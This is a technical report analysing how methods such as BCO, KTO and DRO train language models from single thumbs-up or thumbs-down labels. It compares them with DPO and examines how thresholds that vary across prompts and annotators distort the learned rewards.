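The BCE loss does better than this example, and it guarantees more than the theorem states. For a pair whose rewards differ by d = r_w − r_l, the lowest BCE loss over all shifts is 2 log(1 + e^(−d/2)). If the bad response has a reward at least as high as the good one, this is at least 2 log 2, or about 1.386. So any pair with a BCE loss below 2 log 2 is in the right order, whatever the shift. If the average BCE loss over many pairs is 0.35, at most about a quarter of the pairs can be in the wrong order, because each of those contributes at least 2 log 2 to the total. Using the DPO loss instead would only guarantee that at most about half are wrong.

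These guarantees are useful when the loss can get close to zero. But if annotators disagree about a pair, no model can bring the average loss on their labels to zero, so we need to know where each loss has its minimum.

Suppose annotators compare the same two responses many times, and response 1 has a true reward d higher than that of response 2. Response 1 then wins a share σ(d) of the comparisons. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) writes the expected Bradley-Terry loss as a constant plus a weighted average, over pairs, of the cross-entropy between the true and modelled chances of winning. Cross-entropy is smallest when the two chances are equal, so an unconstrained model trained with the DPO loss fits a reward difference of d.

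When the pairs are split up, response 1 gets a good label in a share σ(d) of the records, and response 2 in a share σ(−d). BCE fits the two responses separately, and each fit is best when the predicted share of good labels matches the observed one. Measured from the shift, response 1 therefore scores +d and response 2 scores −d, so their difference is 2d, twice the true value.

Genuine labels don't have this problem. If people judge each response independently against one threshold τ, BCE fits r₁ − τ and r₂ − τ, which have the correct difference, d. On broken pairs, the difference is wrong by a factor of two because of the −log S term. Every broken pair is a split pair, and BCE can make splits more probable by moving the scores apart.

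| Data | What the model fits for response 1 | What it fits for response 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, DPO loss | only the difference matters | only the difference matters | d |
| Broken pairs, one opponent each, BCE loss | +d | −d | 2d |
| Independent labels, one threshold, BCE loss | r₁ − τ | r₂ − τ | d |

For d = 1 (own example), response 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and the lowest possible average DPO loss is 0.582. At the minimum of the BCE loss on broken pairs, the fitted difference is 2, which implies that response 1 wins 88% of the time. The DPO loss there is 0.665, below the BCE loss of 1.164, so the bound holds. But a model that gave both responses equal rewards would have a DPO loss of 0.693, so minimising BCE achieves only about a quarter of the possible improvement in DPO loss.

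The doubled difference also affects the language model's outputs. An implicit reward is β times a log-ratio of probabilities, so doubling the difference in rewards has the same effect on this pair as halving β in DPO. If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability and β is 1, the DPO solution makes the first response 2.7 times as likely as the second, while the BCE solution makes it 7.4 times as likely. A developer who compares BCO with DPO on broken pairs at the same β may therefore be comparing two different strengths of training.

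It's unclear how closely real training follows this calculation. Datasets usually hold one comparison per pair, as Sun and colleagues point out. A model that memorised those results could push both losses towards zero by making the difference in rewards ever larger, leaving no finite d to double. The factor of two applies only if the model learns a stable win rate from many similar pairs and similar responses are consistently compared with similar alternatives.

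Jung and colleagues write that training the classifier implicitly minimises the DPO loss. In the broken-pair example, training lowers the DPO loss but doesn't minimise it, even with a completely flexible model and unlimited data.

### Good and bad labels from the same prompts

The theorem averages over triples, each containing a prompt, a good response and a bad response. A feedback log might not contain any such triples. BCO instead takes one average over all thumbs-up records and another over all thumbs-down records. These averages add up to the theorem's bound only if the prompts in the two sets have the same distribution. Broken pairs meet this condition because every prompt supplies one label of each kind.

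Other data can fail it badly. In the 2024 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues examined responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo in UltraFeedback, a dataset with prompts from several sources and responses scored for helpfulness. They counted a score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. Labels were balanced for prompts from chat and instruction-following sources, but prompts from question-answering sources and from FLAN, a collection of language tasks, had far fewer thumbs-up. Chat prompts therefore dominated the thumbs-up records, while FLAN and question-answering prompts made up more of the thumbs-down records.

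The inequality still holds, since it is true of any two numbers. If we pair every thumbs-up with every thumbs-down, the BCE loss is an upper bound on the average Bradley-Terry loss over all the pairs. But some pairs contain responses to different prompts, such as a good poem and a bad translation. The partition function does not cancel between different prompts, so the derivation of DPO does not cover these pairs.

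Bayes' rule shows what the classifier learns instead. If it could give any score to any prompt and response, the BCO loss would be lowest at

score(x,y) = log[ p(y | x, up) / p(y | x, down) ] + log[ p(x | up) / p(x | down) ].

The term with p(y | x, up) compares liked with disliked responses to the same prompt, as before, while the term with p(x | up) depends only on the prompt. Suppose FLAN prompts make up 10% of the thumbs-up records and 40% of the thumbs-down records (own example). The prompt term is then log 0.25, or −1.39, which lowers the ideal score of every response to a FLAN prompt, even excellent ones.

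A separate reward model could simply learn this, but it is harder for an implicit reward because a language model's probabilities must sum to one. To lower the implicit rewards of all the labelled responses to a prompt, the model must move probability to unlabelled ones.

The 2024 version corrected for the mismatch by multiplying the loss on each thumbs-down record by the density ratio p(x | up) / p(x | down). In the FLAN example, each thumbs-down on a FLAN prompt would get a weight of one quarter, and the prompt term would disappear from the ideal score. Jung and colleagues called this underlying distribution matching. To estimate the ratio, they trained a classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether a record had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It combined a small frozen model that turns text into vectors with eight logistic regressions, each trained on a different split of the data.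 The classifier's odds equal the density ratio if the two sets of records are the same size. Otherwise, a developer has to divide them by the overall odds of a thumbs-up.

Weighting cannot make up for missing thumbs-up labels. If a prompt has only ever received thumbs-down, its density ratio is zero and its records drop out of the loss. That makes sense if the aim is to reproduce DPO, which also learns nothing from a prompt with no good response to compare, but the dropped prompts may be the ones on which the service does worst.

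The revised version, which Jung and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2025, has no density ratio in its main method. The loss consists of the two plain averages with the shift δ, so the link to DPO again requires the prompts to match. They might not match in HelpSteer2, one of the datasets used in that version, which has two responses per prompt, each with a helpfulness score. Jung and colleagues turned a score of 4 into a thumbs-up and 3 or below into a thumbs-down. A prompt whose responses scored 3 and 2 therefore adds two thumbs-down and no thumbs-up, although DPO can still learn from the difference between the two responses.

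Sun and colleagues are much less worried about comparisons across prompts. They find no theoretical reason to restrict a Bradley-Terry reward model to responses that share a prompt, and they argue that mixing prompts can help. Two responses by the same model to one prompt are often similar in quality, which makes it hard for an annotator to pick the better one. They prove that annotators compare responses to different prompts more accurately on average. The proof assumes that the quality of responses follows a symmetric, single-peaked distribution with the same shape for every prompt, and that annotators do better when the difference in quality is larger.

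Their result concerns annotators who actually compare responses to different prompts, and a separate reward model that can place those responses on one scale, so it doesn't solve BCO's problem with mismatched prompts. In a feedback log, no one has compared the poem with the translation. They are paired only because the loss adds the two averages.

### Rankings from a classifier

Sun and colleagues offer a different defence of training a classifier on separate labels. They argue that a reward model used to pick the best of several candidate responses only needs to put them in the right order, a property they call order consistency. Any strictly increasing function of the true reward will therefore do, including one that doubles every difference in reward.

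They also prove that a model which agrees with annotators will mostly agree with the true order, but this guarantee is weak when annotators make mistakes. In their simulations, annotators are wrong at least 5% of the time, so even the best model can agree with at most 95% of new labels. With these numbers, their formula guarantees the right order for at most about 11% of pairs, while guessing would get 50% right.

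A simpler argument gives a better guarantee. A model can put a pair in the wrong order only if the annotator was wrong or the model's order differs from the annotator's. If each happens for 5% of pairs, the model puts at most 10% of pairs in the wrong order.

To get from pairs to single labels, Sun and colleagues use a union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of two events is no more than the sum of their chances. They state it for the chance that the classifier labels both responses correctly, but it is more useful for errors. If a classifier mislabels 10% of winners and 10% of losers, it gets both labels right in at least 80% of pairs, and so ranks those pairs correctly. As with the BCO theorem, the converse does not hold, because a classifier that wrongly calls both responses good may still score the winner higher.

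On broken pairs, Sun and colleagues interpret the classifier's logit (its score before the logistic function turns it into a probability) as the log-odds that a response beats a random opponent. The phantom reading replaces the pool of possible opponents with a single opponent whose reward is fixed.

Suppose a prompt has three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and annotators compare all three pairs equally often (my own example). The response with reward 2 wins 73% of its comparisons with the reward-1 response and 88% of those with the reward-0 response, or 80.6% overall.

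| True reward | Share of comparisons won | Classifier logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.4% | −1.42 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 80.6% | 1.42 |

The order is right, but neighbouring responses are 1.42 apart instead of 1. The differences are too large because no response is compared with itself, so the best response has weaker opponents than the worst one does. When n responses have nearly equal rewards and annotators compare every pair, the differences in logits are about n/(n − 1) times the differences in reward. This factor is 2 for two responses, as in broken pairs, where each response has one opponent, and 1.5 for three. It approaches 1 as n grows.

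A wide range of opponents has the opposite effect. If every response meets opponents with rewards 0 and 4 equally often, responses with rewards 0 and 4 get logits of −1.05 and 1.05, so the fitted difference is 2.1 instead of 4. No single correction can turn classifier logits back into Bradley-Terry rewards unless we know which responses were compared with each other.

Sun and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley-Terry model is true, a response's logit is at least its reward minus C, where C is the log of the average of e^r over the response's opponents. They treat C as the same for every response, which is correct if all responses face the same pool. In the example with three responses, C is 0.62 for the best, 1.43 for the middle one and 1.62 for the worst. The order of the logits follows from the simpler fact that a response with a higher reward wins more often against any given pool. The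 inequality would not establish that order even with a common C, because it only sets a lower bound on each logit.

If the pools differ, the order can be wrong. Suppose a prompt has four responses with rewards 3, 2, 0 and −1, and annotators compare only the first with the second and the third with the fourth. BCE on the broken pairs fits scores of +1, −1, +1 and −1. The response with reward 0 ranks above the response with reward 2 because it was compared with a worse response. The DPO loss instead fits a difference of 1 within each pair and leaves the order of the responses with rewards 2 and 0 undetermined, since no comparison connects the two pairs.

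## Thresholds that differ between prompts

Users probably don't hold every request to the same standard. Someone who wants a dinner recipe may like almost any sensible answer, while someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may press thumbs-down because one warning is missing. We can allow for this by letting the threshold depend on the prompt:

P(thumbs-up | x,y) = σ( r(x,y) − τ(x) ).

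The variation in τ(x) is mostly harmless if a developer uses the labels to train a separate reward model. But if the developer trains the language model directly on the labels, as in BCO and KTO, the variation can distort what the model learns.

### Why a reward model can absorb the threshold

A separate reward model can give any score to any prompt-response pair, so BCE training fits the score r(x,y) − τ(x). Replies to the same prompt share the same threshold τ(x), so it cancels when a developer ranks them.

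Reinforcement learning with these scores also gives the right policy, because rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy.

The threshold matters if a developer compares scores across prompts. For example, a developer who keeps the top-scoring tenth of all responses for further training will collect too many recipes, because strict readers have lowered the score of every medical answer.

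### The offset that a language model needs

In BCO and KTO, the score is the implicit reward minus some number. Write δ(x) for the number that would be correct for prompt x. Under the optimal policy the implicit reward is r(x,y) − β log Z(x), so the score equals r(x,y) − τ(x) only if

δ(x) = τ(x) − β log Z(x).

The term β log Z(x) is a kind of average reward for the reference model's responses to the prompt, with extra weight on the best ones. In the earlier spreadsheet example, the reference model was equally likely to write a terse reply with reward 1 or a full one with reward 3. The ordinary average is 2, while β log Z(x) is 2.43 at β = 1 and 2.93 at β = 0.1. The offset δ(x) is therefore the difference between people's threshold and this weighted average of the reference model's rewards on that prompt.

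A single shift for the whole dataset, as in BCO, is exact only if this distance is the same for every prompt. If the reference model earns one more unit of reward on one prompt than on another, people must also demand one more unit there. This could be roughly true of users who have learned what to expect from an assistant on each kind of request. It would not be true of users who want a working spreadsheet formula and don't care how hard it was to write.

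The offset can also be written without r or τ. The odds of a thumbs-up are e^(r−τ), so

δ(x) = −β log( average of [odds of a thumbs-up]^(1/β) ),

where the average is over the reference model's responses to x. If the earlier figures of 40% thumbs-up for medical answers and 80% for recipes hold for every response, the offsets are 0.41 and −1.39. A developer doesn't have to find out whether the medical answers are worse or their readers stricter. It is enough to know how often people would approve of what the reference model writes.

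### What the wrong shift does

If the correct offset for a prompt is −1 but the developer trains with a shift of 0 (own example), fitting the labels requires every response to have an implicit reward 1 higher than under the optimal policy. An implicit reward is β times a log-ratio of probabilities, so every response would need e^(1/β) times its optimal probability, which is 2.7 times at β = 1 and about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. No policy can do this, because the optimal probabilities already sum to one.

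The model can still raise the scores of the labelled responses by taking probability from the unlabelled ones. It raises disliked responses along with liked ones because both scores are too low by 1. If the correct offset is +1 instead, probability moves from the labelled responses to the unlabelled ones, as in the earlier FLAN example.

One exact reply of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), with an average probability of one half each, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so multiplying that by 22,000 takes almost no probability from other texts. But training on one terse reply usually makes similar terse replies more likely too, and terse replies as a group may have much of the total probability.

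The spreadsheet example shows what happens then, if we let its two replies stand for all terse and all full answers. With β = 1 and τ = 0, the correct offset is −2.43, and the optimal policy writes the full reply 88% of the time. If the developer instead trains with a shift of 0 and equally many labels for each reply, the result is different. People approve the terse reply 73% of the time and the full one 95% of the time, so raising the probability of either reply would reduce its BCE loss, but raising one lowers the other. The total loss is lowest when the model writes the full reply only 59% of the time, which keeps the two replies in the right order but loses most of the improvement.

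### Why one label per prompt is not enough

Fitting a separate δ(x) for each prompt fails when each prompt has only one label. The offset can be set far below the implicit reward for a thumbs-up and far above it for a thumbs-down, which fits every label perfectly while the language model learns nothing.

A second label on the same prompt helps only if it differs from the first. The best-fitting offset is then the midpoint of the two implicit rewards, and BCE training over many such prompts makes the difference between the rewards twice as large as it should be, as it does on broken pairs. The DPO loss is a better choice for pairs whose labels differ, and it needs no offset.

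Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, run into the same obstacle with a squared-error loss. If they replace each prompt's baseline with its best value, the loss becomes a variance across responses to that prompt, which can't be estimated from one response. With two responses, the loss becomes a comparison between them. Jung and colleagues note that Noise Contrastive Alignment, another method that can use binary labels, has a similar limit because it needs several responses per prompt to deal with the partition function.

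With only one label per prompt, the developer has to pool prompts, for instance by assuming that all recipe requests have about the same offset. If people approve 80% of the reference model's recipes, 100 labels give an estimate of the log-odds with a standard error of 0.25. That is small compared with the gap of 1.79 between the recipe and medical offsets above, but at β = 0.1, an offset error of that size still makes the target probabilities wrong by a factor of 12. Pooling also introduces error if the group mixes easy requests with hard ones, or lenient users with strict ones.

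### KTO's reference point

KTO takes its baseline from prospect theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described people as valuing the outcomes of gambles as gains or losses from a reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge a response in relation to everything the model might have written. The reference point is therefore the average implicit reward of the model's own responses:

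z0(x) = β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ).

(They multiply by β after the subtraction instead of before, which gives the same score.)

We can work out what this would mean as a claim about people. Under the optimal policy, the average implicit reward of the model's own responses is their average true reward minus β log Z(x). Comparing this with the formula for δ(x) shows that z0(x) is the correct offset if

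τ(x) = the average reward of the trained model's responses to x.

The definition fits a user who compares each reply with what this assistant usually writes for that kind of prompt. Jeon and colleagues give a similar account, in which people reward behaviour that is better than they expected. In the spreadsheet example, z0 would be 0.33, giving a threshold of 2.76. A user with that threshold would give the terse reply a thumbs-up only 15% of the time.

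The correct offset is often negative. In general, this happens on prompts where people readily approve of the reference model's answers, as with the recipe offset of −1.39. KTO's reference point can't match the offset on these prompts because it is a KL divergence, which is never negative.

A wrong z0 does less direct damage in KTO than a wrong shift does in BCE. If 73% of people approve a reply, BCE raises its score when the predicted share is below 73% and lowers it when the share is above. With equal weights on the two labels, the expected KTO gradient pushes the reply up whatever z0 is, because more than half of the labels are thumbs-up. The reference point z0 affects only the strength of the push, which is greatest when the implicit reward equals z0. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that z0 exists purely to control the loss's saturation, and they don't backpropagate through it.

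### The estimate from mismatched pairs

Computing z0(x) exactly would require sampling responses from the model throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead reuse the responses in each microbatch, a small group of examples that the computer processes together. They pair the first prompt with the second response, the second prompt with the third response, and so on, with the last prompt taking the first response. The estimate is

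z0 = max( 0, average of β log[ π(y_j|x_i) / π_ref(y_j|x_i) ] over the mismatched pairs ).

The KL estimate excludes correct prompt-response pairs because datasets often contain responses chosen for being especially good or bad, and these have unusually large implicit rewards. A true KL divergence is never negative, so the estimate is clamped at zero. The clamp also makes the estimate less noisy but biases it upwards.

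The estimate gives little information about any one prompt. It uses responses that don't come from the current model, and it can pair a spreadsheet question with a recipe, which the model would almost never write in reply. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the bias and argue that a person's reference point would be biased too, since people give too much weight to outputs they have recently judged. The analogy seems loose, because the user who asked the spreadsheet question has never seen the recipe.

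The definition gives each prompt its own reference point, but in the computation all the prompts in a microbatch share one number, which changes from batch to batch. Richemond and colleagues criticize KTO for this, writing that it assumes a constant partition function across the batch.

### The clamp and the collapse to zero

Jung and colleagues argue that preventing z0 from going below zero holds training back. KTO raises the implicit rewards of liked responses and lowers those of disliked ones relative to z0, so they expect the average implicit reward in the data to stay near z0. But if the responses come from the reference model, their average implicit reward is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative once the model differs from the reference model. In the spreadsheet example, the optimal policy has an average implicit reward of +0.33 over its own responses and −0.43 over the reference model's.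 A baseline that can't go below zero would therefore keep the model too close to the reference model.

When Jung and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with KTO on the Capybara conversation dataset, z0 fell to zero early in training. They also found that DPO and BCO moved the model away from the reference by similar, relatively large amounts, while KTO and plain BCE with a shift of 0 moved it much less.

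The comparison between BCO and plain BCE is the more informative one, because they differ only in the shift. It supports the claim that a baseline stuck at zero restricts movement. KTO differs from BCO in its loss as well, and its gradient shrinks for responses with extreme scores, which could also limit how far the model moves. Running KTO with and without the clamp would test the objection directly. More movement is not always better, since the KL penalty exists to limit it.

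Ethayarajh and colleagues described conditions in which the divergence estimate should go to zero. Developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good responses, and use the resulting model as the reference. If those good responses are also the thumbs-up data for KTO, the model has already learned what they have in common. KTO then mostly spreads the probability of disliked responses over other texts, so the divergence stays small. The model may also learn to avoid disliked texts after any prompt, so that the estimate from mismatched pairs is too low.

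Ethayarajh and colleagues say a developer can set z0 to 0 in these cases to save computation. They consider estimating z0 necessary if there was no SFT or if the SFT data were not part of the KTO data. In their experiments, removing z0 lowered scores on some benchmarks.

The Capybara run matches the first case, because Jung and colleagues had already fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses from the same dataset. The two groups therefore agree about when z0 collapses but disagree about whether the collapse is harmful. The offset formula suggests that it can be, because a baseline of zero is exact only if τ(x) = β log Z(x) for every prompt. This condition is stricter than BCO's, which allows the two to differ by a constant.

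### Equal comparisons, different values

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove a result, their Theorem 4.2, about what comparisons leave out. It concerns two rewards that are equivalent in the DPO paper's sense, so that they predict the same comparisons and have the same optimal policy:

r_b(x,y) = r_a(x,y) + h(x).

Let the value of a response to a person be σ(β(r − z0(x))), with z0(x) the same for both rewards. If h(x) is a positive constant, every response has a higher value under r_b than under r_a. The proof uses only the fact that σ is increasing.

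Suppose β = 1 and z0 = 2 (own example). Rewards of 1 and 3 give values of 0.27 and 0.73, and rewards of 5 and 7 give 0.95 and 0.99. In both cases, the second response wins 88% of comparisons. But rewards of 1 and 3 mean that people dislike the first response, while rewards of 5 and 7 mean that they are happy with both.

The result depends on keeping z0 fixed. If people's reference point is the average reward of the model's responses, adding h(x) raises the reference point by the same amount and the values don't change.

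Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the theorem may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with automated ones. The proof doesn't establish this, because it shows that comparisons can't determine values but not that KTO recovers them. The two rewards in the theorem lead to the same policy, and so to the same implicit rewards and the same computed z0 in KTO. A model trained with KTO therefore can't represent the difference between people who like both responses and people who dislike one.

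### Learning a baseline for each prompt

Richemond and colleagues train a second network to predict the missing term. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), minimises the average of

½ · ( r(x,y) − V(x) − β log[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] )²,

where V(x) is the second network's output. A loss of zero requires π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( (r(x,y) − V(x))/β ). These probabilities must sum to one, which forces V(x) to equal β log Z(x). The constraint that caused trouble for a single shift now determines the baseline.

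Richemond and colleagues prove that this solution is unique if the data cover every response that the reference model could generate. Real feedback logs cover far fewer. If a prompt has only one labelled response, almost any V(x) can give a loss of zero, because the model can adjust the probability of that response and offset the change across the unlabelled ones. In practice, DRO relies on the second network to give similar prompts similar baselines.

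For binary feedback, the DRO paper proposes setting r to 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. The squared error then fits the probability of a thumbs-up instead of its log-odds. V(x) removes the overall level for each prompt, but the threshold still affects the differences between responses. In the earlier example with rewards of 2 and 0.5, raising the threshold from 1 to 3 shrinks the gap in thumbs-up probability from 0.35 to 0.19, so DRO learns a weaker preference on prompts where people are stricter. A logistic loss with the correct δ(x) would recover the reward difference of 1.5 in both cases.

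Richemond and colleagues used numerical scores from UltraFeedback instead of thumbs in their experiments, and T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. With Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, DRO's responses beat KTO's 63.4% of the time at the smaller size and 57.5% at the larger. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because DRO trained on the full scores while KTO received only binary labels, which the researchers made by checking whether each score was above the batch average.

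A comparison within DRO addresses the question more directly. With a separate network for V, the smaller model beat the SFT model 76.6% of the time, compared with 72.1% when V was one number for the whole batch. The version with varying baselines won 54.9% of the time when the two were compared head-to-head. This modest gain may not come only from differences between prompts, since Richemond and colleagues describe the alternative to a single number as a value for each token. Varying the baseline didn't help when one network had to produce both the text and the baseline (55.5% against 57.6%).

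*Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) extends this approach by treating a response as a series of steps. It trains a value network alongside the language model and can use rewards for individual steps of a solution.

Other work adapts DPO to single labels. *ULMA* (2023) combines human demonstrations with judgements of single responses, and its published code includes a "pointwise DPO" alongside the usual pairwise version. Any such method must handle the partition function. If a developer puts the implicit reward into the logistic function without subtracting anything, the offset is zero for every prompt, as it is in KTO after z0 collapses.

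### Choosing the standard

A developer can also choose a standard for each prompt, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues do in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). They train a separate reward model on comparisons and call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt:

P(good | x,y) = σ( r(x,y) − r_ref(x) ).

This is the threshold model with a written standard. Comparisons don't determine the level of the reward for each prompt, but any constant in r(x,y) is also in r_ref(x), so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

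For harmlessness, the reference is a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sample 64 responses per prompt from the model before reinforcement learning and use the 85th percentile of the responses' rewards as the reference. To avoid sampling for every new prompt, they train two models that take a prompt and predict the mean and standard deviation of its rewards, then calculate the percentile by assuming a normal distribution.

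They then train the language model to maximise log P(good) instead of the raw reward. As the raw reward increases, log P(good) rises steadily while the response is worse than the reference and flattens out once it is better. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With raw rewards and a penalty strength of 1, training multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by 10. With log P(good), it multiplies them by only 1.01.

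Because of the logarithm, the threshold matters even with a separate reward model. When Wang and colleagues subtracted r_ref(x) without taking the logarithm, performance didn't change, as expected of a constant that drops out. When they used the logarithm with a reference of 0 for every prompt, the results were worse than with raw rewards. They attribute this partly to the arbitrary level of rewards learned from comparisons. A reward model trained on binary labels doesn't have that problem, because its score is already the log-odds that a response is good. They say it needs no further reference.

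The 85th percentile is a target for training, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that raters use it. But if raters' thresholds did follow such a rule, BCO's single shift could be exact. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed, with the same standard deviation on every prompt. The percentile and β log Z(x) then differ by the same amount on every prompt, so δ(x) is constant. If the standard deviation varies, δ(x) varies too, because β log Z(x) equals the mean plus variance/(2β). At β = 1, δ(x) is 0.54 for a prompt with a standard deviation of 1 and 0.07 for one with a standard deviation of 2.

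## Thresholds that differ between annotators

Two people can agree about which of two replies is better and still press different buttons. An accountant who asks about a spreadsheet formula may give a thumbs-up only if the formula works when pasted in, while a beginner may approve of any reply that points in the right direction. To describe this, we can write τ_a for the threshold of annotator a and keep one reward for everyone:

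P(thumbs-up | x,y,a) = σ( r(x,y) − τ_a ).

Developers often pool the labels of many annotators. If each annotator judges a random selection of replies, pooling makes the differences between replies look smaller but keeps the replies in the right order. But if strict annotators tend to judge the better replies, the order can reverse.

### The flattened curve

The share of thumbs-up in pooled labels is the average of the annotators' logistic curves. In an example made up for this report, half the annotators have a threshold of 2, the other half have a threshold of −2, and two replies have rewards of 1 and 0.

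| | Strict annotators (τ = 2) | Lenient annotators (τ = −2) | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply with reward 1 | 27% | 95% | 61% |
| Reply with reward 0 | 12% | 88% | 50% |

The log-odds of a thumbs-up differ between the two replies by exactly 1 within each group, but by only 0.45 in the pooled labels. A developer who fitted one logistic curve to everyone's labels would conclude that the better reply wins 61% of comparisons, when the true figure is 73%.

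We can calculate the flattening at any level of reward. Write p_a for the chance that annotator a approves a reply and P for the average of these chances. The slope of the pooled log-odds is then

average of p_a(1 − p_a) / [ P(1 − P) ] = 1 − (variance of p_a) / [ P(1 − P) ].

In log-odds, a single logistic curve has a slope of 1, and the pooled curve is flatter wherever annotators differ in how likely they are to approve. In the example, the pooled slope is 0.42 at a reward of 0. Almost everyone approves responses with rewards of 6 and 7, and their pooled log-odds differ by 0.99, close to the true difference of 1. Because the flattening varies with the reward, no single correction factor can undo it.

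If a developer trains a language model directly on the pooled labels, a flattened gap has the same effect as a larger β. With β = 1, training should multiply the ratio of the better reply's probability to the worse one's by 2.7 relative to the reference model, but with a gap of 0.45 it multiplies that ratio by only 1.6.

### Who judges which reply

The order stays the same in the example because the same mix of annotators judges both replies. Each annotator's curve rises with the reward, so any fixed average of the curves rises too. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) proves a similar result for automated grading in which a response earns points for each criterion it meets. With a fixed set of criteria, expected points rise strictly with quality.

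Random assignment keeps the mix of strict and lenient annotators the same on average, but not in every small sample. If each reply gets one label, a quarter of the pairs in the example will have a strict annotator for the better reply and a lenient one for the worse. The developer needs many labels on similar replies before the mix evens out.

Now suppose strict annotators supply 80% of the labels for the better reply and lenient ones supply 80% of the labels for the worse reply. The shares of thumbs-up become

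better reply: 0.8 × 27% + 0.2 × 95% = 41%,

worse reply: 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 88% = 73%.

The worse reply now has a much higher overall approval rate, although each group approves the better one more often. This is Simpson's paradox. More labels would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

This could happen if a service gives its paying customers a stronger model and those customers also expect more. The stronger model would then get the lower approval rate, and a reward model trained on the labels might learn to penalise whatever distinguishes the stronger model's replies.

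Users also choose what to ask. If strict pharmacists ask about drug interactions and lenient home cooks ask for recipes, strict people judge most of the medical replies. In the pooled labels, this looks like a high threshold for medical prompts. Replies to the same prompt are still ranked correctly, because the mix of judges depends on the prompt and not on the reply.

Users also choose whether to click, which is more harmful because that choice can depend on the reply. Suppose a service randomises which of the two replies each user sees. Experts read the long, better reply to the end and rate it 40% of the time, while casual users rate it 10% of the time. For the short, worse reply, the rates are reversed. If the two groups are equally large, experts supply 80% of the labels for the better reply and 20% for the worse one. If the experts are also the stricter group, the better reply again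 gets 41% approval and the worse one 73%, despite the randomisation.

### What a comparison removes

When one annotator compares two replies, the same threshold τ_a applies to both, so it cancels. A developer can therefore pool comparisons from strict and lenient annotators without flattening the curve, even if the strict annotators see better pairs. This protection also applies to broken pairs, but not to genuine thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, because with broken pairs every annotator supplies one good label and one bad label per pair, however strict they are.

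### Removing the threshold from single labels

Statisticians and economists have several methods for handling personal thresholds in yes-or-no data. Nearly all of these methods require the developer to know which labels came from the same person, though not who that person is.

| Method | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| A fitted intercept for each annotator | Annotator IDs and many labels from each annotator |
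| Random effects | Annotator IDs and several labels from at least some annotators |
| Conditional likelihood | Annotator IDs and labels of both kinds from the same annotator |
| Ordinal model with fitted cut-offs | Ratings with more than two levels, and annotator IDs if the cut-offs are personal |

The most direct method is to fit each annotator's threshold, τ_a, as an intercept together with the rewards, as X's Community Notes does for its raters. The annotators must judge some of the same replies, or the reward model must generalise between the replies they judge. If strict annotators judge only medical answers and lenient ones judge only recipes, the labels are not enough to separate strictness from quality.

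Fitting a separate threshold for each annotator exaggerates the differences between replies if each annotator gives only a few labels, for the same reason that fitting a separate offset for each prompt does. Suppose every annotator labels the same two replies, whose true rewards differ by d. A threshold of minus infinity perfectly fits an annotator who approves both replies, and a threshold of plus infinity perfectly fits one who approves neither, so these annotators don't affect the estimate of d. For an annotator who approves just one, the best-fitting threshold is halfway between the two fitted rewards, and the fitted difference is again 2d.

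In the example with thresholds of 2 and −2, the true gap is 1. Pooling the labels gives an estimate of 0.45, while fitting an intercept for each annotator from two labels gives an estimate of 2. Reducing this overestimate takes more labels per annotator rather than more annotators, because each new annotator adds another threshold to estimate. When the rewards are close together, the estimated gap with k labels per annotator is about k/(k − 1) times the true gap, which is 1.5 times for three labels and 1.11 times for ten.

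Economists call this the incidental parameter problem, and *Binary choice logit models with general fixed effects* (2025) credits Neyman and Scott with identifying it in 1948. *probitfe and logitfe* (2016) explains that errors in the intercepts spread to the other coefficients because the model is nonlinear, and it provides bias corrections for models with two sets of intercepts. *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (2018) points out that the problem arises when the number of intercepts grows with the number of observations. It is therefore minor for a developer with fifty contractors who each label thousands of replies, and most severe for a service with millions of users who each click twice.

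A developer can use a random-effects model, which treats thresholds as draws from a distribution, usually a normal one, and estimate the distribution's mean and spread instead of estimating each threshold freely. The probability of an annotator's labels is an average over the thresholds the annotator might have. Annotators who always press the same button still contribute to the estimates, and the method does not need to give them infinite thresholds. In the example, if an annotator gives a thumbs-down to two replies with reward 0, the chance that the annotator is strict rises from 50% to 98%.

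If every annotator gives only one label, the developer cannot tell a wide spread of thresholds from noise in how people read, as with the single judge in the earlier examples, so some annotators must give several labels. The usual random-effects model also assumes that an annotator's threshold is unrelated to which replies they judge. That assumption fails in the 41% and 73% example, where the model would wrongly count some of the annotators' strictness against the better reply. This bias fades with many labels per annotator, because the labels outweigh the assumed distribution of thresholds.

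**Conditional likelihood.** The split-pair result removes τ_a without estimating it. It extends to an annotator who labels k replies and approves m of them. Given that number m, the probability that the annotator approved a particular set of replies is

exp( sum of rewards in that set ) / [ the same expression summed over every possible set of m replies ].

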